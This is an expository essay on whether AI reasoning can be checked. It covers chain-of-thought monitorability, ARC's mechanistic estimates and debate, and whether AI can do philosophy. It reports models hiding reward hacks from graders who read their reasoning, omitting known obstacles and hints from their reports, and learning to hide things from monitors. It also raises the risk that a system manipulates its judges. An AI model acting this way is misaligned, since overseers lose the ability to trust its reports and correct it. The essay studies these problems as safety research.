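Google found some evidence of this in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. While the grader could see the reasoning, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, but words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable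 run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The effect may not always be so large. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown some of its graders the reasoning of recent models during training, but when it investigated, it found no large effect on monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

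OpenAI now recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This guideline is part of OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reward-based training of their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something it is still working towards, and the guidelines don't cover how anyone uses a model after training.

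Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders removes one reason for the model to disguise it, but doesn't make it complete or sound. Claude and DeepSeek R1 left hints out of their written reasoning in ordinary tests, and Astra's reasoning usually didn't explain its poor work on safety tasks.

The rule also conflicts with process supervision, which rewards good steps, and with Christiano's hope that people would teach corrigibility by supervising individual steps of reasoning. One compromise would be to have the model write a private chain of thought that monitors can read but no grader sees, and then a separate argument that the judge could reward for being sound. But a model could still learn to write arguments that have nothing to do with its private reasoning.

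Bakker and Anwar (2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*) instead train the reasoning directly, without a monitor. They reward a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's answer. Suppose a reader thinks the model is equally likely to recommend design A or design B, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the text makes one of them 90 per cent likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text has removed about 0.53 bits.

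This method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. That is promising, but text can predict an answer without having caused it. For example, a model that picks the first design listed and then argues only for that design would also write text that is very informative about its answer.

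### Looking inside the model

Explanations could also be checked against the computation that produced the answer. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is developing mathematical tools that may eventually help. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher there who speaks only for himself, describes the plan:

1. Watch training and detect structure as it appears in the model.
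2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that predicts how the model behaves from its internal numbers, or weights.
3. Estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on the inputs it is likely to receive.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Ordinary testing means running the model on many inputs and waiting for a failure, which could be too rare to show up. ARC instead wants "mechanistic" estimates. It has no precise definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

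Its example is the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 40, someone who assumes that the rest are similar would estimate an average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04, which means that 52 per cent have an even number of prime factors.

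A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 known scores therefore don't change the estimate for any other number. The estimated average is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero, so the estimated share is almost exactly 50 per cent.

Nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated in this way, and an estimate based on a false assumption could be badly wrong. ARC hopes that whenever an estimate fails like this, there is a structural reason that people could find and give to the estimator as advice. So far, its researchers have a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. The method works on average across random weights, but training produces very particular weights. ARC says in the post that it doesn't yet fully understand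 a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it.

Examining only the finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were this hard to interpret, inspecting them would not show how the model reaches its answers. ARC therefore wants to record each structure as training creates it, which resembles Christiano's plan for an overseer who understands the whole training process.

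Even a good estimate of how often a model fails wouldn't show why it recommended design A today. ARC has a separate idea for that, called mechanistic anomaly detection. If people understood why a model usually does well, they might be able to tell when it gets a good score on a particular input for the wrong reason. They could then tell whether it recommended design A because of ridership or because of the order of the designs. Nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the post's author can't explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models do well.

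Outside researchers are starting to examine some of these questions at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether monitors could detect reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals. Their work could show whether a model's explanations are reliable enough for some purposes. A judge would still have to decide whether the reasons they uncover are good ones, because an accurate account of how a model reached its answer might reveal an honest mistake.

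### Certifying only the argument

A judge can also assess only the argument for an answer, without reading the model's private reasoning or asking where the answer came from. This is enough for a proof in Lean. Debate allows something similar for other claims, since an opponent can attack an argument without knowing how the model thought of it.

But an argument can be sound in everything it states and still omit what matters most. In the transit example, design A is faster at rush hour and design B is faster in the evening. Without lying, a model that favours A for some hidden reason can present only the rush-hour figures, and one that favours B can present only the evening figures. An opponent may point out the missing figures, but without an opponent, the judge may never see them. The same applies if a model omits the bridge that nobody will pay for. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz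 quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

A judge who certifies only arguments also has to start again with every answer. That may be practical for a few important decisions, but amplification depends on people not having to do it. If the person at the top of the transit tree can't assume that the copies used good methods, they need an argument for each copy's answer and for every answer it relies on.

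## Can reasoning be certified where no answer can be checked, as in philosophy?

No timetable or proof checker can settle how much a night cleaner's six minutes should count compared with an office worker's, or whether insects can suffer. Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) claims that a good long-term future depends on answering many such questions correctly, although people find them hard. If so, an amplified system will have to answer some of them or help people answer them, and its overseer will have only the arguments by which to judge the answers.

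### Two separate risks

In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai distinguished two ways an amplified system could be worse than people at working out what people value.

In the short run, the risk is that the system has to improvise a substitute for the way people work out what others value, and that the substitute may work much worse. People begin with expectations about what others value, which they partly inherit and partly pick up over a lifetime. They also have some way of learning more, which may involve changes in the connections between brain cells, but nobody understands it well enough to copy it. Dai's argument about knowledge that people can't put into words applies here to values.

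People sometimes notice flaws in how they think about values and use philosophical reasoning to fix them. In the long run, a system with a worse metaphilosophy might change its methods for thinking about values for the worse, find no improvement it could be confident in, or improve them so slowly that its other abilities far outpace them.

Dai considered these risks independent. Suppose a system asks a city's planners good questions and learns within a week that they care about people who work at night. That doesn't show that it could later work out whether the interests of digital minds should count. A system that would eventually correct its own mistakes could also do a lot of damage first.

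Christiano saw no sharp change between the short run and the long run. For the long-run problem, he relied on the system being free to admit ignorance or delegate. He accepted that this might lead to a world where moral progress falls behind other kinds of progress because nobody can automate it, or where dangerous misunderstandings are more common. He wanted an AI system that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limits.

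He also questioned why these two abilities deserved special attention, since systems might equally fail to learn how to negotiate treaties, make laws or anticipate problems five years ahead. By Dai's reasoning, there could be thousands of independent risks. Dai replied that a system might not need a separate skill for each task. If it were good at predicting consequences and choosing between them, it could work out sensible laws without copying human lawmakers. But it would need to know which consequences people value and use sound philosophical reasoning to improve that knowledge. A failure in either ability would affect many others, which seems a good reason to treat them separately.

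A system could delegate to any of several processes. Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes an acquaintance who expects an early AI system to help people copy human minds into computers, and then to leave philosophical questions to the copies. Dai has imagined a group of leading philosophers and AI researchers working in a safe place without a deadline.

But as Dai objected, knowing when to delegate also takes metaphilosophical competence, either in the system or in a user who overrides it. Suppose a city asks a model to minimise the average delay per passenger. An average counts everyone's minutes equally, but the model may treat the task as arithmetic and miss the question of whether they should count equally. It would then answer that question without flagging any uncertainty. Recognising a hard question may take less skill than answering it. Someone who never learned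 calculus can still recognise an integral sign, but philosophical questions often have no such marker.

### What metaphilosophy would have to supply

Dai would like people to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It is painfully slow, but he knows of no kind of problem that it couldn't eventually solve. He divides it into three activities:

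1. People propose ideas, arguments and objections.
2. They evaluate the ones they already have.
3. They change how they do both, in light of past arguments.

The history of the definition of knowledge shows all three. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes, correctly, that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. He had to think of his cases, and other philosophers had to see that they refuted the definition. Philosophers then learned to test new definitions against beliefs that are true by luck.

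A model might learn to predict how people evaluate arguments, and developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working but sees no way to be confident that it would. The model could learn from only a few examples of people having new philosophical ideas, and the third activity happens largely inside people's heads, where nobody can record it. An overseer who only approves or rejects arguments has the same limitation, because approval covers only the second activity.

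One commenter expected people to understand metaphilosophy only after solving more ordinary philosophical problems. They might then notice that a few methods, such as translating a problem into a standard form, had solved many of those problems, and find reasons to expect the same methods to work on new ones. Dai thought a whole class of problems could be easier to understand than a single problem in it. For example, someone who programs an AI system with a good theory of decision-making doesn't need to understand every decision the system will face.

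AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* suggests what the common method might be. It describes philosophical reasoning as finding valid ways to split the world into parts that people can study separately, so that a physicist, for example, doesn't need training in psychology. It proposes starting by formalising the algorithms that find these splits. Amplification needs something similar, since it depends on how well people split questions. But a judge could use a formal account of splitting only if it explained what makes a split valid.

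### Proof, agreement and track record

In mathematics, a proof can end a dispute, though it may need repairs first. Philosophers can write formal proofs too. Suppose a model argues that insect suffering is bad because suffering is bad whoever feels it, and insects suffer. A program such as Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but this wouldn't help the judge much, because anyone who rejects the conclusion can reject one of the premises.

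Another of Dai's commenters explained that philosophers have no agreed set of basic steps. An objection that nobody has thought of may refute any step, and another objection may refute that one. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical problem. The theorems about debate assume that the judge can settle the last claim in a debate, but in philosophy that claim may be as controversial as the original question.

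Agreement on a philosophical answer is a poor substitute for proof. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer at any time and never signals that it has finished. Suppose a program must determine whether a second program ever stops. It prints "no", runs the second program, and changes its answer to "yes" if that program stops. Its final answer is always right, but someone who sees "no" on the screen can't tell whether it is final. According to one commenter, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief stood for about 2,300 years. A judge who relied on agreement would have approved it throughout.

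Another weakness of agreement between models is that, like a majority vote among copies of one model, it adds little when the models share blind spots. Without known answers, the judge can't easily tell whether they do.

A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with people who reason under protected conditions. People would then act on answers that most of the models considered acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems, and that nobody would test for this if the class was still unknown. He thought the proposal much riskier than either understanding philosophy properly or leaving the questions to a protected group.

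A track record would be better evidence, but philosophy doesn't produce one. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, contrasts philosophy with forecasting. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2040, but people can grade the same forecaster on shorter-term forecasts or on old ones. Similarly, they can test a type of safety case on systems where failure would do little harm. Ethics has no comparable test, because people can observe how moral opinions change and where they settle, but not whether the settled opinions are right. The critic who bet against 200 of a model's claims could collect because somebody eventually found out which were true, whereas bets on ethical claims could never be settled that way.

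### Each generation grades the next

People seem to know many things they can't check, which gives some reason for optimism. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved beyond the visible universe. Nobody can observe them, but we know they still exist. People also developed philosophical ability without evolution selecting for it, so it may emerge in AI systems too as they become more intelligent.

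The writer, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein, thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models above most undergraduates in philosophy and below doctoral students, based on his impression of their answers rather than an experiment.

One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder":

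1. Human philosophers design tests and grade models on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the models' conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the models until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers can train several different models to act as graders, and trust the results on questions where the models they train converge.

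The ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, though they couldn't have written his books. In the debate experiments, too, strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them. But those experiments used programs and puzzles with known answers, and nobody can measure that difference the same way in philosophy.

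The difference also has to persist at every step. If each generation kept 95 per cent of what the first philosophers meant by good reasoning, and nobody restored the rest, about 60 per cent would remain after ten generations. A later generation might notice the loss and repair it, but by then the human philosophers might not understand the arguments well enough to tell whether the change was a repair or a further loss.

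When Adelstein discussed the idea in a Forethought interview, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed the risk that people would select against moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

The ladder is open to this risk because Bentham's Bulldog lets graders treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning. His example is a model that concludes the Earth is flat, which is reasonable because people have checked the Earth's shape. But one of Dai's commenters feared that an AI system might conclude that insects matter more than humans. A grader who treats this conclusion like the flat Earth will mark the model down even if its argument is good. If the grader ignores the conclusion, they lose one warning that the argument may contain a hidden flaw.

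He acknowledges that different ladders might never converge. An ideal follower of Kant, who judges actions by duties, may be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by how much they benefit everyone affected. He replies that the view that philosophy is only about formal skill can't easily explain how people know as much philosophy as they do. This reply works only if people do know the answers he has in mind, and one of those is a solution to a probability puzzle that he admits is still in dispute.

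### Borrowing methods from checkable questions

The essay's other main proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI. Instead of asking anyone to judge philosophy directly, his plan tests ways of forming beliefs on questions that have checkable answers:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories, and another to how well a theory fits the data.
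2. They test the systems on mathematics, physical science, forecasting and other subjects where people can find out who was right.
3. They put philosophical questions to the systems that did best and trust the answers, possibly after combining several systems' views.

A judge who followed this plan would certify a method by its results, without having to understand its arguments. The plan would work well for mistakes that are the same in every subject. Suppose ten news reports predict that a candidate will win, and all ten rely on the same poll. Without the poll her chances would be even, and the poll makes her twice as likely to win as to lose, so her probability of winning is 67 per cent. A system that treats the reports as independent will double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and give her a 99.9 per cent chance. Over many elections, about a third of its near-certain predictions of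 this kind will be wrong, so the developers will reject the system.

Suppose the systems read ten arguments that fish can't suffer, and all ten rest on the assumption that suffering requires a neocortex, a part of the brain that fish lack. A system that learned to trace news reports to a common source should also detect the shared assumption and count it only once. Its record is a good reason to trust it here, because detecting a shared assumption doesn't require knowing whether the assumption is true.

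Other habits don't carry over to philosophy. Suppose a physical theory fits 999 readings out of 1,000, and the instruments give about one false reading in 1,000. A system that keeps the theory and disregards the exception will usually be right. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however many cases fit it. If the system applies the same habit to the definition of knowledge, it will find that justified true belief fits 999 everyday cases and fails for someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock. It will dismiss the clock case as a bad reading and keep a definition that most philosophers consider refuted.

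Shulman could reply that the tests include mathematics, where one counterexample also refutes a general claim. A system that did well in both physics and mathematics would have learned both habits. But it would still have to decide which habit a philosophical question calls for. Most people think a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. This intuition conflicts with the rule that one should save as many lives as possible. The system could treat the intuition as a false reading or as a counterexample to the rule. Moral philosophers disagree about which is right, and high scores in physics and mathematics don't settle the question.

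The tests also can't distinguish between systems that differ only in their values. If one system counts the night cleaner's time equally and another counts it at half the rate, they can still make the same forecasts and get the same scores. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral reasoning may go wrong if it starts from the wrong intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least avoid common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. That would remove some errors, but someone has to decide that an intuition is a bias before correcting it, and in ethics people often disagree about that. Shulman's plan is therefore better at identifying systems that reason badly than at certifying one that reasons well about ethics.

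### Is philosophy like the other sciences?

The plan looks more promising if philosophy works much as other subjects do. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the philosopher's view that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, systems that could automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy.

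The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but isn't confident. Dai has argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods look different, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both. A commenter added that logic and set theory formalise mathematics and that Solomonoff induction formalises science. Both formalisations are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Anyone who claims that philosophy is just another science needs to explain why people understand it so much less well.

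Dai has recently become less hopeful. Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope was for systems that are both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. He argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that these aims may conflict. A good alignment researcher seems to need a correct understanding of what values are, but philosophers have not settled this, so a competent philosopher should currently be uncertain about it. If he is right, a system confident enough about values to do alignment research may be too confident to be a good philosopher. He isn't sure how much weight to give this argument.

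In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the most advanced systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect some lag is that developers can automatically reward a model for a program that works or a proof that a computer accepts, but they have no comparable reward for good philosophy.

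### If there is no correct way to do philosophy

There may be no correct metaphilosophy to find. Dai considered this possible and wished more people would study the question. One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected that people's ways of doing philosophy reflect only their assumptions and surroundings. He also thought that long abstract reasoning goes astray without regular feedback from reality, and he expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking alone. Dai couldn't see which philosophical questions a company would help answer.

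Carlsmith takes the same possibility seriously, especially for ethics. There may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral ideas to a question such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want an AI system to extend those ideas as they would, which he calls "human-like philosophy". A judge would then need to certify that the system reasons in a way people would endorse.

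Bentham's Bulldog thinks that moral truth would be easier for AI systems to find if it depended on people's attitudes, because one can verify what people would care about under other conditions. In a modest test, a model could predict what a panel of people will think, after a month of discussion, about using pigs, and the panel could then hold the discussion. This would measure how well the model understands those people over a month, but it couldn't show what they would think after a century, or about cases too complicated for them to understand.

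Even a model that predicted people perfectly might not reason as they would when it made its own decisions. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people do philosophy, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it that way themselves. He doesn't think people have to solve every philosophical problem in advance. People often make philosophical mistakes and usually recover, and an AI system that isn't sure how to apply a concept can often ask. He would first build systems that follow instructions and don't try to escape human control, and then use them to work on harder philosophical problems.

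He makes an exception for manipulation, which can't wait, because even those first systems may be able to manipulate the people who use them. A very capable system could influence people in ways that nobody has yet classified as fair or unfair. To avoid manipulating them, it would have to extend the concept of manipulation to new cases in a way they would endorse, even when they can't understand those cases. A judge would have trouble checking whether it has done so, because a judge it had manipulated would approve.
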